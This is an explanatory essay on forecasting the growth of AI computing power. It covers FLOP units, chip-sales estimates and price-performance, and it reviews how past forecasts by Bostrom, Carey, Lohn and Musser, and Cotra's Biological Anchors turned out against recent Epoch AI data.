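# Whether computing power will keep growing exponentially, and what hardware budgets mean for AI research

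## What a forecast of computing power has to cover

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) buy enormous amounts of it. They use it to train models, which means having chips adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a mass of examples. They also use it for many smaller runs to test ideas before the final one, and afterward for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Models trained with more compute and data have consistently done better, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. People who want to predict how fast AI will advance therefore often start with how fast the hardware will grow.

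A forecast has to cover both whether the computing power available for AI will keep growing exponentially for another ten years and who will be able to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these questions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), warning that AI researchers did not necessarily have the world's best supercomputers.

A forecast of exponential growth needs to specify a rate. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, whether that factor is 1.1 a year or ten. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth has slowed sharply but is still exponential. A forecaster wants to know whether it can continue at close to the present rate.

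Estimates of a group's access to computing power depend on whether they count the chips it owns, the chips it uses, or the chips it uses for research. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind gets only part of its parent company's huge fleet of chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute was experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than for the final training run of a released model.

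### Operations, speeds and number formats

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a whole computer, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Older texts write "ops" for the speed and "Tops" for a trillion operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, so it is measured in FLOP.

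Writers often confuse a total number of operations with a number of operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either. A legal summary, Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, defines training compute as a number of operations "per second". The European Union's AI Act uses a total, and presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024, performs close to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need about ten billion H100s to reach it.

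The "16-bit" matters because a chip's speed depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the numbers are less precise but the arithmetic is faster, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The 32-bit format holds about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). AI developers have learned to work with less precision, which accounts for some of the past speed-up. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a move from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

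The measured trend also depends on the number format. For Nvidia's data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 1.43 years at 16 bits, 1.67 years at 32 bits, and between 2.05 and 3.79 years at 64 bits. Over a decade, that means growth of about 127-fold at the 16-bit rate and about 6-fold at the slowest 64-bit rate.

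Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less, so the 147,645 A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in early 2022 come to only 46,554 H100-equivalents.

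The unit is calculated from specification sheets, but performance on real work also depends on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another. The difference can be large. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Four quantities under one name

People use "computing power" to mean at least four things: the number of transistors on a chip, the computing speed a dollar buys, the total computing power of the chips sold, and the compute used in the largest training run.

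Moore's law describes transistor counts, but it was originally about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50. He observed that it had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

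Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore (1975) split the growth into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He reported that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", largely designs that left less of the chip's surface idle. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old pace, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Forecasters can still split a trend into its sources and check how much more growth each can provide.

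Neither paper forecasts the speed of computers or contains the eighteen-month doubling that many later writers quote as Moore's law. Bostrom quotes that doubling too, but conceded in a note that it is unclear exactly what the law says. He proposed reading the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find other ways to raise computing power than shrinking transistors.

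Price-performance is the more useful quantity for AI because developers link chips by the thousand, so a buyer who wants more speed can add as many chips as the budget allows. Prices per chip are also misleading. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, yet Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of that gain came from lower-precision arithmetic, which a transistor count would not capture.

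Price-performance has a weakness as a measure of technology, because prices include the seller's profit. Google gets its own TPU v6e chips at close to production cost, and Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar Google spent on them bought 5.9 times as much speed as a dollar spent on H100s. An outside buyer would probably have got less. The same technology is cheaper for some groups than for others, which affects who can use it.

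The total computing power sold each year depends on price-performance and on how much buyers spend. The installed stock is what accumulates from those sales. If sales multiply by 2.5 every year, the stock soon grows at about the same rate, because the last two years' purchases make up 84 percent of everything ever bought.

Training compute for the largest run can change independently of all of these. A company can raise it by giving one model a larger share of its chips or by training for longer, even if no one adds hardware. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European threshold.

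### From dollars to chips, and from chips to a trained model

Two identities connect these quantities. The first converts money into hardware:

compute bought = dollars spent × price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that year's H100 price of $26,000, the money would have bought 2.3 million H100s. But most of it went to newer chips, and the average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much speed as a dollar spent on H100s, so the quarter's purchases came to roughly 5.3 million H100-equivalents.

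This calculation uses the price of the chip alone. Servers, networking and buildings cost extra, so dividing a company's whole capital expenditure (its spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers) by the price of a chip greatly overestimates how many chips it buys.

The second identity converts hardware into a trained model:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × duration

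Training always uses well below 100 percent of the chips' peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues report that training runs for language models usually achieve 20 to 60 percent, and that leading runs last two to four months. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 40 percent use of that peak, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Training required 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 67 days at that speed, or 134 days at 20 percent.

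The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ comes from a separate method that uses no information about the hardware. Training performs about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes. Two of these operations produce a prediction and four calculate the correction. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and six times their product is 3.8 × 10²⁵. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically differ by no more than a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, a factor of two is about five months of growth.

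### The arithmetic of exponential growth

Forecasters express growth rates as a yearly factor, as powers of ten per year, or as a doubling time. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year gains log₁₀ *g* powers of ten a year and doubles every 0.301 / log₁₀ *g* years. For *g* = 2.5, the logarithm is 0.398, so the quantity doubles every 0.76 years, or about nine months. Over ten years it grows by 3.98 powers of ten, or about 10,000-fold. A yearly factor of 2.5 is a 150 percent increase, though it is easily mistaken for 250 percent.

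Below are Moore's 1975 rate and three recent rates from Epoch AI, with the factor each would give if it held for a decade.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's 1975 rate) | 1.41 | 2 years | 0.15 | 32 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 9,500 |
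| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million |

Using Moore's law to forecast AI compute would give a figure too low by a factor of 300 over ten years, mostly because it leaves out growth in spending. Computing power sold is spending multiplied by price-performance, so their growth factors multiply too. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, spending must be growing by about 1.7. If spending levelled off, computing power sold would grow by a factor of 54 over ten years instead of 9,500.

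The growth rates in the last two rows cannot both continue for ten years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. If the largest run takes one percent of a year's new computing power today, in ten years it would need about ten times that year's entire supply.

Small errors in a growth rate also compound. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in price-performance is 36 to 66 percent a year. Over ten years, price-performance would grow by a factor of 22 at the low end and 159 at the high end.

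### When hardware is the binding constraint

A hardware forecast helps predict AI progress only to the extent that hardware limits it. Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would speed things up but more of the other inputs would not. An AI chip, for example, needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A manufacturer with processors for 100 chips and memory for 60 can ship only 60, even if it makes more processors. Epoch AI thought memory was perhaps the most binding constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

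AI research is less rigid because its inputs, which include compute, data, ideas and skilled people, can partly substitute for one another. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less compute, lets a group make up for some of the hardware it lacks. A group with plenty of hardware can try many ideas instead of choosing carefully among them. To find out whether compute is the main constraint on a particular group, one would compare what it could achieve by doubling only its chips with what it could achieve by doubling only its staff. The answer could easily differ between a university department and a large company in the same year.

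Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. This is good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that research in particular is short of compute, because the same companies also need chips to serve paying customers.

After fixing the quantity and its unit, a forecaster checks how earlier predictions fared, measures the current trend, and tests it against the limits of chip technology, supply and money. The forecaster then determines which groups have the hardware, how a small budget affects research, and how long a slowdown in hardware growth would delay AI progress.

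## How earlier hardware forecasts were made and how they turned out

Since the 1990s, forecasters have tried to work out when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and enough time has passed to check much of what they predicted. Most of them compared the computing power available with the power they thought human-level AI would need, then converted the gap into years:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂ (power needed ÷ power available)

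A forecaster who overestimates the computing power needed by a factor of eight predicts a date three doublings too late, whether the wait is ten years or fifty. Overestimating the doubling time by 50 percent makes the whole predicted wait 50 percent too long, so the error in years grows with the length of the forecast.

### The 1997 forecast

Bostrom forecast when a computer would match the human brain's processing power. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The fastest machine in that season's TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, was ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives it a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10¹² operations per second and a measured speed of 1.34 × 10¹² on Linpack, a test program that solves a large set of equations. Starting from the peak rather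 than the measured speed would move the forecast by only five to eight months.

He made two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the higher one, he started with about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he assumed 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together, which makes some of their signals redundant.

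The lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Engineers already knew how much computation a robot needs to detect edges in an image, which the retina also does. Moravec used this to estimate the computation per neuron, then scaled it up to the whole brain. Bostrom expected the retina to be more efficient than the rest of the brain, since evolution had probably optimized a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, the estimate would be too high for the rest of the brain. But the lower figure applied only if programmers learned to replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something more efficient, and nobody yet knew enough about the brain to do that.

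For the growth rate, he used the eighteen-month doubling time that people usually quoted and the twelve months that the latest data suggested. The formula then gives these dates:

| Power needed (operations per second) | Doublings from 1.5 × 10¹² | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |

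His printed dates run up to two years later than the exact arithmetic.

Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012. Physics limits how much information a given volume can hold, so exponential growth must eventually stop, but he thought the law would lose its credibility long before that. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007. But growth had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and engineers were working on many possible successors, including shorter wavelengths of light for printing circuits, stacked layers, new materials and more processors working in parallel. A modern chip factory already cost more than $2 billion, and he also expected funding to level off sooner or later.

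He thought that from 2012, past growth would no longer be a good reason to expect more, though he did not predict that growth would stop then. Forecasters would have to examine directly what was physically possible, which would tell them what engineers could build if people wanted it, but not when.

All these dates were for the world's best experimental supercomputers. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as fast, or less if funding agencies came to appreciate AI's potential.

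### How the hardware dates turned out

Both dates were right. The first machine to pass 10¹⁴ was IBM's Blue Gene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its measured speed was 7.1 × 10¹³ in November 2004 and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ in June 2005, after IBM doubled its size, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. In a postscript in October 2005, Bostrom gave its speed as 2.6 × 10¹⁴ and noted that it had passed Moravec's estimate. The next month, TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) reported that it was still the only machine to have passed 10¹⁴.

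He had been too optimistic in an earlier postscript, written in August 2000. He wrote that hardware seemed to be advancing somewhat faster than expected, because IBM was working on a Blue Gene machine that would exceed 10¹⁵ in about 2005. The record at the end of 2005 was 2.8 × 10¹⁴, little more than a quarter of that.

The date when supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations per second depends on whether speed means theoretical peak or measured performance. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ in June 2016 but measured 9.3 × 10¹⁶ on the Linpack test, according to the SC Blog (2016). Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to pass 10¹⁷ on Linpack, measuring 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in June 2018, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2018). Both years fall between 2015 and 2024. From ASCI Red to Summit, the record doubled every 15 months on average, halfway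 between the two rates in the forecast.

Growth in supercomputer speed was already slowing by then. In the same 2018 summary, TOP500 noted that the combined speed of all 500 machines was growing well below the long-term trend it had followed until 2013. Since Summit, the record has doubled only about every two years. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is 18 times Summit's speed, compared with about 84 times if the old pace had continued. LineShine kept first place in November, on a list with just 27 new machines, the fewest ever, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported. The slowdown began almost exactly at the point beyond which Bostrom did not trust the trend to continue, though his fifteen-year limit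 was a rough judgment and the match was probably partly luck.

Improvement in computers built for AI did not slow down. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. They also note that owners submit machines to the TOP500 voluntarily, so the list is a poor guide to AI hardware. A forecaster who relied on it alone would have missed most of the growth that mattered for AI.

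Hardware reached brain-equivalent speed as forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with it in 2005 or 2018. Bostrom had said that software was also necessary, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. In 2008 he gave superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

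### How long AI researchers waited

AI researchers waited at least seven years after Blue Gene/L for a machine of 10¹⁴ operations per second. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) compares two training runs. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2017, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used 300,000 times less. A machine running at 10¹⁴ operations per second could have trained AlexNet in an hour and a half. AlexNet was the largest AI experiment of its time, yet even if its training had taken only a day, the hardware would have averaged just 6 × 10¹² operations per second.

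By 2017, Google was preparing to rent out a single device rated at 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ operations per second therefore took between seven and twelve years, close to the decade Bostrom had allowed.

The wait for 10¹⁷ operations per second was much shorter. In May 2018, Google promised more than that from each "pod" of its third-generation AI chips, as TOP500's *Google Offers Glimpse of Third Generation TPU Processor* reported. A pod is a group of chips linked to work as one machine, and the previous generation's pod had reached 1.15 × 10¹⁶. Summit passed 10¹⁷ on Linpack in June 2018.

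This comparison favors Google, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and AI chips use shorter, less precise ones. Summit was built partly for AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New DOE System Named No. 1 on Latest TOP500 List*. Figures from Pilz and colleagues imply that Summit's peak speed at 16 bits is somewhat under 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than thirty times the speed of Google's pod. But low precision is probably good enough for this forecast, which allowed only 5 bits per signal in the brain.

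Fast machines were also not necessarily used to train AI models. Pilz and colleagues found several very large AI supercomputers in 2017 and 2018, but their owners used them mostly for scientific research. A safer date is 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. That took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 36 days at a steady 10¹⁷ operations per second. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) says the system OpenAI used was effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. Counted this way, the wait was two years from Summit, or four from when TaihuLight reached its peak speed. The wait shrank because funders came to appreciate AI's potential, as Bostrom thought they might, although the funders were mostly companies.

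### Forecasts of when the money would run out

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Forecasters began asking when such fast growth would have to stop, and Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to sustain it.

At that pace compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising a little more slowly, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. For the US government he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1 percent of national income, similar to the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Starting from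 the roughly $10 million that AlphaGo Zero had cost, the largest experiment would reach the company limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in 5 to 6. If specialized chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last 3 or 4 years longer, or about ten years in all.

His notes contain an easy mistake with growth rates. He calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. The two numbers are nearly the same here only because 0.97 is so close to 1. For a quantity that doubles once a year, the same mistake would make growth look eleven times too fast. With the mistake corrected, his costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and each limit arrives three to six months sooner.

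The trend broke long before anyone reached these limits. GPT-3 used only twice as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Lohn and Musser estimate that training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million at Google's advertised prices if the chips had run constantly at full speed, and consider $4.6 million more realistic. The early break is consistent with Carey's forecast, because he had warned that his dates were upper limits and that growth might stop sooner. It counts against the forecast of Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

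Breaking down the earlier growth would have given forecasters some warning. The same downward price trends could explain growth by a factor of 3 to 32 over the six years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The remaining factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 must have come mostly from researchers using more chips for longer. Researchers who start with very small budgets can raise them that much once, but not repeatedly.

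Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise in early 2022, using a doubling time of 3.4 months and a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On that trend, a run at the end of 2021 would take just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. By October 2024 a single run would cost a larger share of the economy than the Apollo program did in a year, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the entire US gross domestic product (GDP). If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the June 2026 date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

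One forecast, which proved right, was that the growth trend in training compute would break within two or three years at most, and perhaps already had. When GPT-3 came out, its training run was already well below the 20,000 petaflop/s-days needed to stay on the trend. The run for Grok 4, in 2025, used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, roughly a thousandth of what the old trend would have required by then.

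They were less successful at predicting what would come next. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on larger models, and advised policymakers to concentrate on attracting talented researchers rather than on outspending rivals. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also said that demand for the largest models appeared to be slowing. Growth in training compute did slow, from more than elevenfold a year to about fivefold, but fivefold growth still multiplies compute by about 3,000 in five years.

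Lohn and Musser had identified two obstacles besides cost, one of which was the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single run on the old trend would need all of them for three years. They got the 35 million by assuming that data centers, which brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, also received 37 percent of its chips. That estimate was much too high, because data center chips cost far more than gaming chips. Lohn and Musser suspected as much, and Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's A100 sales also suggests it. But the trend was so steep that even a fiftyfold overestimate moves the date by only 19 months.

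The other obstacle was communication between chips. A large model must be split across many processors that constantly exchange results, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main impediment to larger models. One of the biggest models of 2021 ran on 4,480 processors. By March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the AI company xAI had a machine called Colossus with 200,000 AI chips, and its hardware had cost about $7 billion. Engineers had managed the congestion well enough to keep building larger systems, and companies had been willing to pay for them.

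### Biological Anchors and the neglected input

The most influential forecast of this kind was *Biological Anchors*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated the total compute needed to train a human-level AI, rather than the speed needed to run one. Because nobody knew the figure, she used several biological quantities as guesses, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. One was based on the computing power of the human brain, and another on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

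She then projected growth in effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Her median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, was in the 2050s. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated model in which AI also speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, revisited the forecast. It relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's inputs with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. They were close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic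 progress, which they put at 30 percent a year and Crox put at 200 percent, or a tripling every year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

Cotra had acknowledged doing very little research on this input. Her main source was a study that measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on a broad one. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a simple task like AlexNet's, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

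The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the date. If effective compute had to grow a trillionfold from its 2020 level, it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time without adjusting it, the wait would have been about 18 years.

These figures are better evidence about the forecast's inputs than about its conclusion. Alexander calls the headline date wrong mainly because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, and they could be mistaken too. Still, the original model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, including algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a range for each input, she would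 probably have seen how much the forecast depended on the input she had studied least.

### Which inputs went wrong

Forecasters made their smallest errors on hardware speed and price. For twenty years, the supercomputer record stayed between the two growth rates Bostrom had chosen, and Cotra was close on price. When forecasters got prices wrong, they tended to be too cautious. Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) forecast that the cost of AI computing would fall tenfold per decade, while at Epoch AI's current rate, price-performance would improve 54-fold per decade.

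Forecasters made larger errors about spending, some too high and some too low. Extending the 2012 to 2018 trend implied absurdly large budgets within a few years. Dismissing the trend was also a mistake. Bayesian Investor considered growth rates of 15 to 100 percent a year for AI hardware shipments and settled on about 15 percent, the rate for ordinary processors, reasoning that a fair amount of Nvidia's recent growth was a fad. According to Pilz and colleagues, the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 90 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Cotra did better by estimating how much companies would be willing to spend instead of extending a trend.

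Forecasters studied algorithmic progress less than any other input. Lohn and Musser considered it, but they used the same AlexNet data as Cotra. They noted that algorithms had become 25 times as efficient between 2012 and 2018 while compute had grown 300,000-fold, and concluded that better algorithms could not make up for a slowdown in compute. That conclusion was reasonable for those years, when compute was growing unusually fast. In Crox's figures, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so the two contribute almost equally.

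The compute required is still the least certain input. Carey cites estimates of the brain's speed ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁸. He explains the median by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1.2 million operations per second each, but he gives the result as 10¹⁸ when it is 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasting methods for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, gave very little weight to forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware because the estimates vary so widely, brains work differently from computers, and a good algorithm can make up for a lack of hardware.

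This uncertainty matters more when computing power grows slowly. If power doubles every 18 months, as in the slower 1997 case, crossing the full range of brain estimates takes 57 years. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 11 years. A slowdown in hardware would therefore delay human-level AI and also make its date harder to predict.

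## Measuring how fast AI computing power is growing

Computing power for AI is growing by a factor of 2.5, 3.3, 4 or 5 a year, depending on the measure. Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI. Ranges in parentheses show uncertainty where Epoch AI has estimated it.

| Series | Growth per year | Period | Data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 (4 to 6) | since 2020 | estimates for the largest models | How much work goes into the largest models? |
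| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | since 2024 | mostly chip makers' accounts | How much hardware does the world add? |
| Largest single data center | 3.3 (2.3 to 5.1) | since August 2024 | ten successive records | How much can one owner build in one place? |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4 | 2023 to 2025 | power capacity at three year-ends | How fast does a leading developer's supply grow? |
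| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) | since 2020 | 38 language models | How much growth comes from training for longer? |

A frontier model here is one that was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Chip sales are the series to use for the total computing power available to AI. The other series measure how much of that power companies concentrate in one building, one company or one model. They can grow faster than chip sales only until that concentration reaches its limit.

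### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI processors and related equipment. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what executives told investors about each one, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. For Google's chips, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, the company that handles their production, and estimates the price from manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon.

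Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that provide one check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7 percent lower than Huang's.

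An error of that size hardly affects a forecast. If Epoch AI always undercounts by 7 percent, the growth rate stays the same and every date shifts by about a month. An error that changes over time matters more. For example, if Nvidia cut its prices and Epoch AI failed to notice, the estimates would understate how fast sales were growing.

Sales also overstate how much hardware developers can use, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

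### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single straight line to the logarithm of sales in every quarter and estimated that quarterly sales had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reported growth by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, which is below that interval.

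The older estimate averaged a boom with the slower growth that followed. According to Epoch AI's own table, sales rose from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT came out. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year, although sales never grew steadily at that rate. The estimate's uncertainty interval assumed a constant growth rate, so it could not allow for a slowdown. Over ten years, 3.3-fold rather than 2.5-fold annual growth would give sixteen times as much computing power.

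Gaps in the early data also affect the estimate. The figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so a quarterly trend counts their appearance in the data as growth. Epoch AI expected this to make little difference because those makers accounted for less than 10 percent of production. That holds for the total of all chips sold up to March 2024, but in the table they make up 25 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2024. Recorded sales grew 3.1-fold a year between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but 2.6-fold a year if the period starts one quarter later. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth is 2.8-fold a year from either starting point.

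An older Epoch AI series covers only Nvidia and counts all installed chips rather than each quarter's sales. By that measure, computing power has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Forecasters who quote any of these rates should therefore state the starting date and which chipmakers are included.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Sales come in bursts as new chips arrive, so a few quarters can be misleading. For example, shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, a pace that would mean sixteenfold growth in a year. Epoch AI's table has about 0.8 million for the third quarter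 of 2025, so shipments grew about 2.5-fold over the year, the same as the market.

All these figures use peak speeds. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so the 2.5 figure could understate growth in useful work, at least for serving users.

### The largest data centers

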